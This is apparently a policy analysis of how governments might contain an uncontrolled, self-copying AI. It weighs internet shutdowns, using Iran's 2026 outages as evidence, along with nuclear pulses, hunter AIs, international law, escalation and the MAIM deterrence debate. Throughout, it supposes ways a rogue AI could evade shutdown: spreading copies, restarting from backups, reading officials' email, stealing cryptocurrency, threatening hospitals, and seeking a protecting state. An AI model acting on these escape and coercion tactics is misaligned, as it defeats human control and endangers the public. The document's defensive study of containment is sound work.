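This redundancy helps an AI because it can copy itself even over a poor connection. A model with one terabyte of files would take about 22 hours to send over an ordinary household connection of 100 megabits per second, and about nine days at a tenth of that speed. A shutdown that removed 99 per cent of the world's capacity would ruin video calls and most online business, but it would only slow the copying. It would be more effective at stopping copies on different continents from working closely together.

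Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet. They would also find it harder to notice if the shutdown had failed. New copies in a country that was supposed to be cut off would be clear evidence of failure, but reports of them might have to arrive by radio.

### What Iran's shutdown cost

Iran cut its population off from the global internet twice in 2026, so there is recent evidence of the damage a national shutdown does. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests, and lasted 20 days. The second began on 28 February, when the American and Israeli attacks started, and the government began to restore access on 26 May (Cloudflare, 2026). Soon after the second shutdown began, connections to the outside world fell to about 1 per cent of their earlier level, according to the monitoring group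 NetBlocks (SBS, 2026).

SBS also repeats the group's description of the outage as the longest nationwide one on record. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* cites a longer outage in Libya in 2011, which lasted nearly six months but affected about one-fifteenth as many people.

The government could do this because international traffic passes through gateways and companies that it controls (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). It only had to give orders to a few companies. Countries with many independent operators would find it much harder. American law has allowed the president to close communications facilities during a war or threat of war since long before the internet existed, but having the legal power does not provide a technical plan for a shutdown.

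Several people have estimated the direct losses, and their figures are close together:

- Iran's communications minister put them at $35.7 million a day, according to NIAC, an Iranian American organisation.
- An official of the country's Chamber of Commerce estimated $30 million to $40 million a day, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw.
- NetBlocks calculated a total of about $3.29 billion for the 88 days of the second shutdown, according to Independent Persian. That is about $37 million a day.

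Indirect losses may have doubled this. NIAC cites independent economists who put the full cost at $70 million to $80 million a day, or more than $6 billion over the 88 days.

The agreement between estimates of direct losses is weaker evidence if they rest on similar methods. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) gives the formula used by the fact-checking site Factnameh, which multiplies Iran's daily output of $1,016 million by the digital economy's 4 per cent share to get $40.6 million. This assumes that the whole digital economy stops and that nothing else suffers, and neither is quite true. By the same formula, a shutdown in the United States would cost about $8 billion a day, because its economy is some 80 times larger and the digital share is about 10 per cent. The actual cost would probably be higher, since card payments, deliveries and much of the health system also depend on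 the internet.

Young people who worked online lost their incomes, but not all of the harm was financial. In OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026), a woman in Tehran said that for months she could barely speak to her sons abroad. The war was also damaging the economy, so nobody can separate the shutdown's economic effects exactly from the war's.

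Iran's shutdown would have only partly blocked an AI, because a slow domestic network stayed up for basic services, state news and messaging. An AI already inside Iran might have used that network to move between computers there. Cutting it off from that network too would have meant higher costs than these.

Satellite internet can also keep people online during a network shutdown. On 30 September a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink terminals spread widely in Iran, the government would have to cut the country's electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut the internet. Digital Impact Lab thinks the statement was mostly meant to discourage people from buying terminals, and points out that terminals with batteries or generators might stay online during a power cut. A national power cut would stop water pumps and hospitals as well as banks.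 It would also knock homes offline sooner than well-equipped data centres, which have generators that homes usually lack.

### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The broadest measure Vermeer considers is exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground. Their radiation would knock electrons loose in the upper atmosphere and produce a powerful electromagnetic pulse, though the blast would not reach the surface. The pulse would cause a sudden voltage in anything that conducts electricity, with higher voltages in longer wires. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, it would produce about 500 volts even in a wire one centimetre long, which could destroy small components connected to it. A slower part of the pulse could damage long power lines and transformers.

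Vermeer concludes that such an attack would make sense only if four assumptions all held. The pulse would have to damage enough of the electronics that the AI depends on. Enough suitable weapons and missiles would have to be available. The attack would have to hurt the AI's plans more than it hurt people's ability to survive and keep fighting. And other nuclear powers would have to refrain from massive retaliation, even though the launch would look like a first strike to them.

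The first assumption is doubtful mainly because buildings weaken the field. A windowless building with metal walls reduces it about tenfold, so the centimetre of wire would receive about 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a useful amount. Modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks only a real pulse could settle how much damage it would do. The United States caused one in 1962, when a nuclear test 400 km above the Pacific put out some of Hawaii's streetlights about 1,400 km away, but that is weak evidence of what a pulse would do to a modern data centre.

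As for the number of weapons, a single explosion at a suitable height could affect more than a million square kilometres. Most of that area would receive less than half of the peak strength, however, and only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer supposes, as an extreme example, that a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land had to receive a strong pulse. The number of detonations would be

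(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150.

This is a minimum, because the areas would have to overlap to leave no gaps. Circular areas in the most efficient pattern would need about 21 per cent more, or just over 180. Covering the 48 connected American states alone would take 50 to 100. The United States has several thousand warheads, but it would need missiles able to deliver them to the right heights, and it would have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody knows how long that would take, and an AI that survived the first explosions could use the time.

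Attacking a small number of known data centres would take far fewer weapons, but Vermeer observes that the authorities could instead cut the power to them, with much less damage and less risk of retaliation. The pulse is therefore of most interest when people don't know where the AI is, which is also when it takes the most weapons and does the most harm.

It might not leave people with the advantage. The AI could survive in a shielded building or restart from a backup, while hospitals, water companies and the armed forces lost much of their electricity and many of their computers. The defenders might not learn that the AI was still running until its attacks resumed, because they would have destroyed most of the equipment they used to detect them.

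### How copying changes the result

All of these measures are easier to use against an AI that runs in one place. Companies already spread their most popular models across several data centres, as Vox points out, and an uncontrolled AI could do the same. Somani and colleagues included autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers had identified in advanced models by July 2025. Replicating in a test is easier than surviving outside one, where an AI must also keep finding suitable chips and either pay for them or hide its use of them. An AI's ability to do this for long against determined opponents is much less certain than its ability to copy a file.

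If the authorities have a 95 per cent chance of finding and shutting down each site where an AI runs, and the chances are independent, they have about a 60 per cent chance of shutting down all of them when there are ten sites, and about 8 per cent when there are fifty. In practice the chances would not be independent. If every copy hid in the same way, investigators who found one might quickly find the rest, but a hiding method that defeated them at one site could also defeat them at the others.

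Missing a few copies matters because they can replace the others. Suppose again that each copy makes another every ten days on average, and that there are always enough computers for them. After the authorities stop a share *f* of the copies, the AI needs

ln(1/(1 − *f*)) ÷ 0.1

days to return to its earlier size. The table shows the result.

| Share of copies stopped at once | Days until the AI is back to its earlier size |
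|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 7 |
| 90 per cent | 23 |
| 99 per cent | 46 |
| 99.9 per cent | 69 |

Stopping 99 per cent of the copies instead of 90 per cent gains only another 23 days, for a total of 46, though it could mean switching off many more buildings in many more countries. Nothing short of stopping every copy would end the problem for good, and even that could fail if somebody found the files on a forgotten disk and ran them. Still, 46 days might be very valuable if people used them to repair their networks and trace the remaining copies. The AI would also struggle to grow back this fast if few spare chips were available, which is another reason to watch who rents them.

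Network shutdowns, by contrast, slow the copying but leave existing copies running. In the earlier example of court orders, each copy lasted 14 days and made 1.4 others, so the AI kept spreading. A network shutdown that cut the copying rate from 0.1 a day to 0.02 would reduce the 1.4 to 0.28, and the AI would die out. But the investigators hunting the copies use the internet too. If they took 60 days to find each copy without it, instead of 14, each copy would make 1.2 others. The AI would still be spreading, and the shutdown would do enormous harm to everyone else. Investigators would need a separate way to communicate before anybody shut down the network.

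Vermeer's third option is to use other AI systems to hunt the copies. One version, which his RAND colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needed. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but they remain speculative. A hunter might have to be as independent as the AI it was hunting, and people could then lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be that it could openly use whole data centres, while its opponent would have only the computing power it could steal. However, this option would return the conflict to the digital domain, where the AI was supposed to be stronger.

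Copying also makes timing harder. If the authorities shut down each building as soon as they find it, the surviving copies are alerted to the search and may move. If they wait to shut down every known building at once, the AI has longer to do harm and make new copies. Suppose they have found eight of ten sites. Waiting a week for the last two is sensible if investigators are close to finding them and the AI is doing little damage, but not if it is about to double in size. Shutting down sites in several countries at the same minute also requires operators who have already agreed to act and know whose call to trust. Vermeer recommends settling such arrangements before a crisis, because quick, coordinated action by many local authorities could achieve more than anything the United States could do alone.

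## Keeping the escalation within limits

A government may know which building an uncontrolled AI is running in, be able to destroy that building, and still have good reasons to hold back. If the building is in another country, the law restricts what the government may do there, and the other country may think it is under attack. The AI may retaliate where the defenders are unprepared. People may also rely so heavily on AI systems that switching them off would do nearly as much harm as leaving them on.

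### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the main rule on force between countries, forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that these differ from lesser ones in their "scale and effects". Most governments that have published a view apply the same test to hacking, and NATO's threshold also depends on it. A cyberattack that kills people or wrecks a power station can therefore be an armed attack, while stealing data is not. The law is less clear on an attack that crashes a stock exchange without breaking anything, and the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, records disagreement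 among its experts about such a case.

A victim of an armed attack may still use force only if it is necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it is no greater than stopping the attack requires. The classic statement of necessity comes from the case of the *Caroline*, a steamboat that carried supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to rebels against British rule in Canada. In 1837, British forces crossed the river at night and set the boat on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The boat belonged to private owners in a country at peace with Britain, so it resembles a rented server more closely than most later cases do. If local engineers could shut down such a server within the hour, Webster's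 test would rule out a missile strike on it.

Lawyers still argue about when a state may use force against non-state attackers operating from another state's territory. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) examines three approaches. One depends on whether the attack is attributable to the host state. Another relies on the UN General Assembly's definition of aggression, which includes sending armed bands abroad or being substantially involved in sending them. The third allows force if the host is "unable or unwilling" to stop the attackers. The United States used this argument in 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent, but several governments reject it.

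The first two approaches fit an uncontrolled AI badly because no state sent it. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that Article 2(4) presupposes a connection between a state's conduct and the harm. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened without that conduct, and whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible. A country where an AI happens to rent a server has done little that would pass the second test.

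The "unable or unwilling" doctrine fits somewhat better, but it grew out of cases in which governments did not control their own territory or sheltered the attackers. A host government that can send an electrician is able to help. If it has scheduled a court hearing in a few days, it is also willing, though slow, and the doctrine sets no deadline. A government whose hospitals were failing would probably treat the delay as inability, and other governments would probably be divided over whether to accept this.

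Where the host is innocent, the attacked state might instead plead necessity, which is distinct from the necessity condition in self-defence. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may break an obligation to another if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if it does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. One of the commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and nobody protested. The plea does not require anyone to be at fault, so it might also apply to an AI that nobody directs, which is in some ways more like the oil than like an army.

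The plea of necessity can't excuse breaking the most fundamental rules of international law, and lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among them. It might therefore excuse deleting files on a server in an innocent country, but it would hardly excuse an air strike on the building that houses the server. It is also unavailable to a state that contributed to the danger, so the United States might be unable to use it if the AI had escaped from an American company that the government had failed to regulate.

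The table adds consent, countermeasures and retorsion as possible legal bases. Countermeasures are temporary breaches of an obligation, meant to make another state stop its own breach. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats.

| Legal basis | What has to be true | Could it allow force? | Difficulty with an uncontrolled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The host agrees | Yes, as far as the host agreed | The host may be slow, or want the AI for itself |
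| Self-defence | An armed attack that nothing milder would stop | Yes | No state sent the attacker |
| Countermeasures | The host has broken a duty | No | The host may not have known about the AI |
| Plea of necessity | Grave and imminent peril, and no other way | Probably not | The acting state may have helped cause the peril |
| Retorsion | The act is lawful anyway | No | Probably too weak |

Consent avoids nearly all of these arguments, so the most useful legal preparation is to get it in advance. Two governments could agree that each will disconnect a site within, say, four hours of a verified request from the other, and settle who pays if the request is mistaken.

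### How a shutdown can look like an attack

Officials in the host country will see an explosion or an intrusion, but they may know nothing about the AI. The building might also hold military data. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Escalation*, list 15 factors that make an act more likely to cause escalation, based partly on six historical cases from the Suez crisis to the American destruction of a satellite in 2008. Some concern the rival's perceptions, including whether the act goes well beyond recent exchanges, could be the prelude to a wider attack, threatens command systems or political leaders, or kills people. An American strike on a large Chinese data centre could easily meet all of these criteria, even if it was meant to save both countries from the same AI. Mazarr and colleagues stress that the risk depends on perception and can't be reduced to a single number.

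A warning helps by giving the host another explanation for what it sees. Imagine that the host puts the chance that its rival is about to start a war at 5 per cent, and is sure that such a war would begin with a strike on this data centre. If it knows of no other reason for a strike, it might put the chance of one without a war at 2 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a strike then raises its estimate of war to

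0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.72.

But suppose the host's own engineers have confirmed that an uncontrolled AI is in the building, and the host therefore puts the chance of a strike at 50 per cent even if no war is coming. The same strike then raises its estimate of the chance of war only to about 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the host needs evidence it can check, since an unsupported warning could be a pretext.

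Warning the host government about a strike is risky, because an AI that reads the government's email will learn about the strike too. The government might also decide to move the AI somewhere safe and keep it. A trusted government that is warned early can shut down the AI without a strike. If the government might hide the AI, it may be safe to warn it only shortly before the strike, but that would still be better than giving no warning.

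China and the United States had a near miss in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report of it. An American special operations analyst used an AI chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment.

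CNN published its report on 18 September. On 20 September, American and Chinese officials met in New York and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). No official has said that the ship had anything to do with the agreement.

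The American and Chinese governments did not use the same word for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a channel for "SI incidents", because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI. More seriously, they had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. If an AI on Chinese servers were attacking American banks, the two governments could disagree about whether this was an incident. Huxiu reported in late September that the channel was still only a concept.

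Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, and they call for "a habit of talking" in their title. Two earlier crises support their argument. During the border fighting of 1969, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao Zedong, but the Chinese operator refused to connect him. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test calls between technical staff would make it more likely that somebody would answer in a crisis. They would also help staff recognise each other, which matters if the AI can imitate a voice.

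### What the AI could do in return

The AI could also change domain. If it is losing its servers, it could threaten to disable a hospital network, publish officials' private messages or pay somebody to damage a substation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares an AI on the loose to a rogue state. North Korea pays for its weapons partly by stealing cryptocurrency, and an AI could fund itself the same way while copying itself to scattered data centres and blackmailing its opponents.

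An AI that makes threats must get people to believe them, just as a government must. It could do this by causing a short outage as a demonstration. Carrying out some threats would also harm the AI. Bringing down the electricity grid would cut power to any of its copies without generators, so a threat against hospital records or card payments would be more believable.

The AI might also find a government to protect it. An isolated regime could offer it a data centre in return for stolen money or help with hacking. Anyone who wanted to close the data centre would then have to confront a state, possibly one with nuclear weapons. The defenders would at least have somebody to threaten again, and they could also try to outbid the AI, for example by offering to lift sanctions. They would probably have to offer less if they did this before the regime came to depend on the AI.

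In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten". If so, its counter-moves would not be restrained by fear of the next round, which Kahn thought restrained both superpowers. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a more hopeful case, in which the AI would gain less from seizing control than from peace. The game then resembles Salib and Goldstein's with enough trade added, and each side keeps the peace only if it trusts the other to do so. The model suggests that shutting down harmless AIs on suspicion could make others more dangerous. It applies mainly to AIs that have not attacked anyone, so it offers little help with one that is already attacking hospitals.

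The best protection against retaliation is to remove the AI's means of carrying it out before taking the main action. Hospitals can switch to paper, engineers can put substations under manual control, and banks can pause large transfers. An observant AI will notice some of these preparations, so they have to be quick or routine enough not to stand out.

### The search for a pressure point

A government that wants to influence an opponent by hurting it needs a target that matters enough to change the opponent's mind but not enough to provoke unacceptable retaliation. RAND's researchers call this the "Goldilocks Challenge". Their *Managing Escalation* (2024) examines whether past leaders could find such targets in three crises between nuclear powers: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Chinese–Soviet border conflict of 1969, and the crisis of 1995–96, in which China fired missiles into the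 sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups.

OODA Loop's *What Does the Nuclear Age Teach Us About Managing Escalation?* reproduces the findings, which are mostly discouraging. Leaders had little control over how their actions looked to the other side, which could read a message into unauthorised or unrelated events. On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Leaders did not always realise at once that a crisis had begun. The value they put on a target changed during the conflict, and new or reorganised decision-making bodies could change whose opinion counted. A leader who was losing control of events might escalate rather than give in, sometimes just to find out what was going on. Nuclear threats increased fear without changing behaviour much. In all three cases, the weaker nuclear power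 had provoked the stronger one.

A suitable target may exist even if nobody can identify it. Suppose the opponent will change course only if it loses something it values at 40 or more, and will retaliate unacceptably if it loses something it values at more than 60. Any target between 40 and 60 would then work. But if the side choosing the target could be wrong about each limit by 15, it needs a target worth at least 55 to be sure of having an effect and at most 45 to be sure of avoiding unacceptable retaliation, and no target meets both conditions. If it could be wrong by only 5, it could safely choose any target worth 45 to 55. The limits may also move during the conflict.

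Three crises are a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and none became a major war. Still, the difficulty looks worse with an AI, because nobody has had years to study its values. If its copies began to disagree, it would be an even less stable target for a threat than a government after a reshuffle.

An article in War on the Rocks uses the same problem to argue that the United States should plan to defeat a Chinese attack directly rather than punish China for it. The equivalent for an AI is to disable it rather than punish it. Disabling it removes the lower limit, because the defenders no longer need to change the AI's mind. The upper limit remains, both for the AI and for the country whose building they would switch off.

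### Slow decisions and growing dependence

Before a government acts abroad, an analyst usually has to convince a superior, lawyers have to approve the plan, and ministers have to meet. The host country then starts the same process. If these four steps take 2, 6, 12 and 24 hours, the total is 44 hours, which is long enough for an AI to send a terabyte of its files twice over an ordinary household connection.

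Software could respond in seconds, but a faster response is not always better. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a legal study, considers it highly problematic to let automated systems take otherwise unlawful measures in self-defence, as countermeasures or on grounds of necessity. Such systems do not seem able to establish the facts on which the law depends. In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, for example, a person who took the time to read corrected a machine's mistake.

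A sensible compromise is to match the authority required to the harm a mistake would do. An engineer on duty could isolate a suspicious server hall for an hour, a minister could extend the isolation to a day, and only the cabinet could approve action abroad. False alarms would then be affordable. If isolating a hall for an hour costs $200,000 and nine in ten alarms are false, catching each real case costs $2 million, far less than the damage from an AI that escapes.

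Growing dependence is harder to deal with. Each year, companies and public services hand more of their work to AI systems, and the employees who knew how to do it without them leave. So the harm a shutdown would do to the defenders, *C* in the decision rule, rises even if the AI they face stays the same. In the first row of the invented table for that rule, *C* was 15 and the shutdown was worth ordering while *C* was below 28. If *C* grew by 20 per cent a year, it would pass 28 in the fourth year. The defenders might not notice, because people often discover that one service depends on another only when both fail.

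The best answer is to make services able to run without AI for a few days and to practise this regularly. This lowers *C* and reduces the harm the AI can do by attacking the same services. RAND argued in 2026 that such resilience becomes more important as AI incidents spread more easily through infrastructure and supply chains. It also argued that even a modest advantage in resilience could help a country that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. But spare staff and paper records cost money every year, so competitors without them can charge less. Most companies probably won't make these preparations unless regulators or insurers insist.

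### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, proposed the most detailed escalation ladder for AI so far. They were thinking about a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They expect that no great power would let a rival get it first, because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. Each would sabotage the other's project if it came too close. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The ladder has five steps:

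1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model or the production of chips.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power stations.
4. Physical strikes on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

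They want governments to discuss these steps with each other before a crisis. A rival that knows which projects would provoke sabotage can avoid them, and is less likely to mistake an attack on its cooling system for the start of a general war. They write in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the scheme can work only if the United States makes its position on destabilising projects clear. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

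Critics doubt that governments could tell when a rival had crossed the line. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that counting chips and data centres would have given no warning of DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese model surprised American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had made it cheap to train. A government could also sabotage a rival by mistake after seeing it stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service. Each side might then strike early because it expected the other to do so. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* also lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons.

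Hendrycks prefers to draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this comes too late and could happen too fast, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The proposal also seems circular to MIRI, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they can't see when to carry it out.

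Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. On mistakes, they argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme. This last reply is only half convincing because, although governments would misread each other anyway, a policy of sabotage on suspicion makes the consequences of each misreading worse.

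Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat would deter, because a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, and so might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Whether they are right depends on what the state has to give up. Suppose it values a monopoly on superintelligence at 100, a sabotaged project at 0, and ordinary AI without a recursion at 40. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is worth 100(1 − *s*), so the state does better to comply once *s* exceeds 0.6. If complying meant giving up AI altogether and was worth 0, the state would do better to race unless sabotage was certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja aim the threat mainly at recursion, so a complying state could keep ordinary AI.

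But sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI observes that Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and that developers can restore a saved version of a spoiled model. If a sabotaged project is still worth 30 because it can start again, racing is worth 100 − 70*s*, and *s* has to exceed about 0.86. Governments that could not achieve this would be tempted to add punishments, and so to climb towards the top of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful in itself, and that heavy spending on protecting a project leaves a state less to spend on research and reveals its intentions.

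The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worth making only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π,

where *I* is the cost of striking, *D* the damage from retaliation and π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal first. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize has to exceed 1,020 if π is 0.5, and 9,100 if π is only 0.1. Well-protected missiles therefore make waiting safe. In the model's race to human-level AI, the winner dominates completely, so the loser can't retaliate and gains no safety by waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such objections miss the point, because MAIM relies on sabotage before a rival wins and not on retaliation afterwards. It doesn't even need the victim to know who did it. That is a fair answer, but it means that everything depends on acting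 early, when the evidence is weakest.

Striking a nuclear power's data centres could also start the war that the escalation ladder is supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) therefore doubts that either the United States or China could eliminate the other's programme. It adds that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but may also overlook the danger of a rogue AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that it would probably not last. They prefer cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence.

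Some of RAND's researchers would rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make America's AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would have less reason to attack it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds mutual restraint and assurances. Neither approach requires anyone to detect a secret project in time, though a government that expected to lose everything to a rival might not find resilience very reassuring.

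MAIM is a plan for influencing rival states, whose governments can read a warning and order a company to stop, but an uncontrolled AI may have no government behind it. Covert sabotage and open cyberattacks would also be poor choices against an opponent that is better at hacking, and a physical strike would leave copies elsewhere untouched. MAIM's preparations could be more useful than its escalation ladder. Remote data centres, inspectors who know where the chips are, and an understanding that a strike on a server hall is limited in purpose would all help two governments deal with an AI that neither controlled. Both would want to stop it and could start by talking to each other. But a state that wanted to cripple its rival's project would also have a reason to claim that an uncontrolled AI was hiding there, so the rival would want to see the evidence first.
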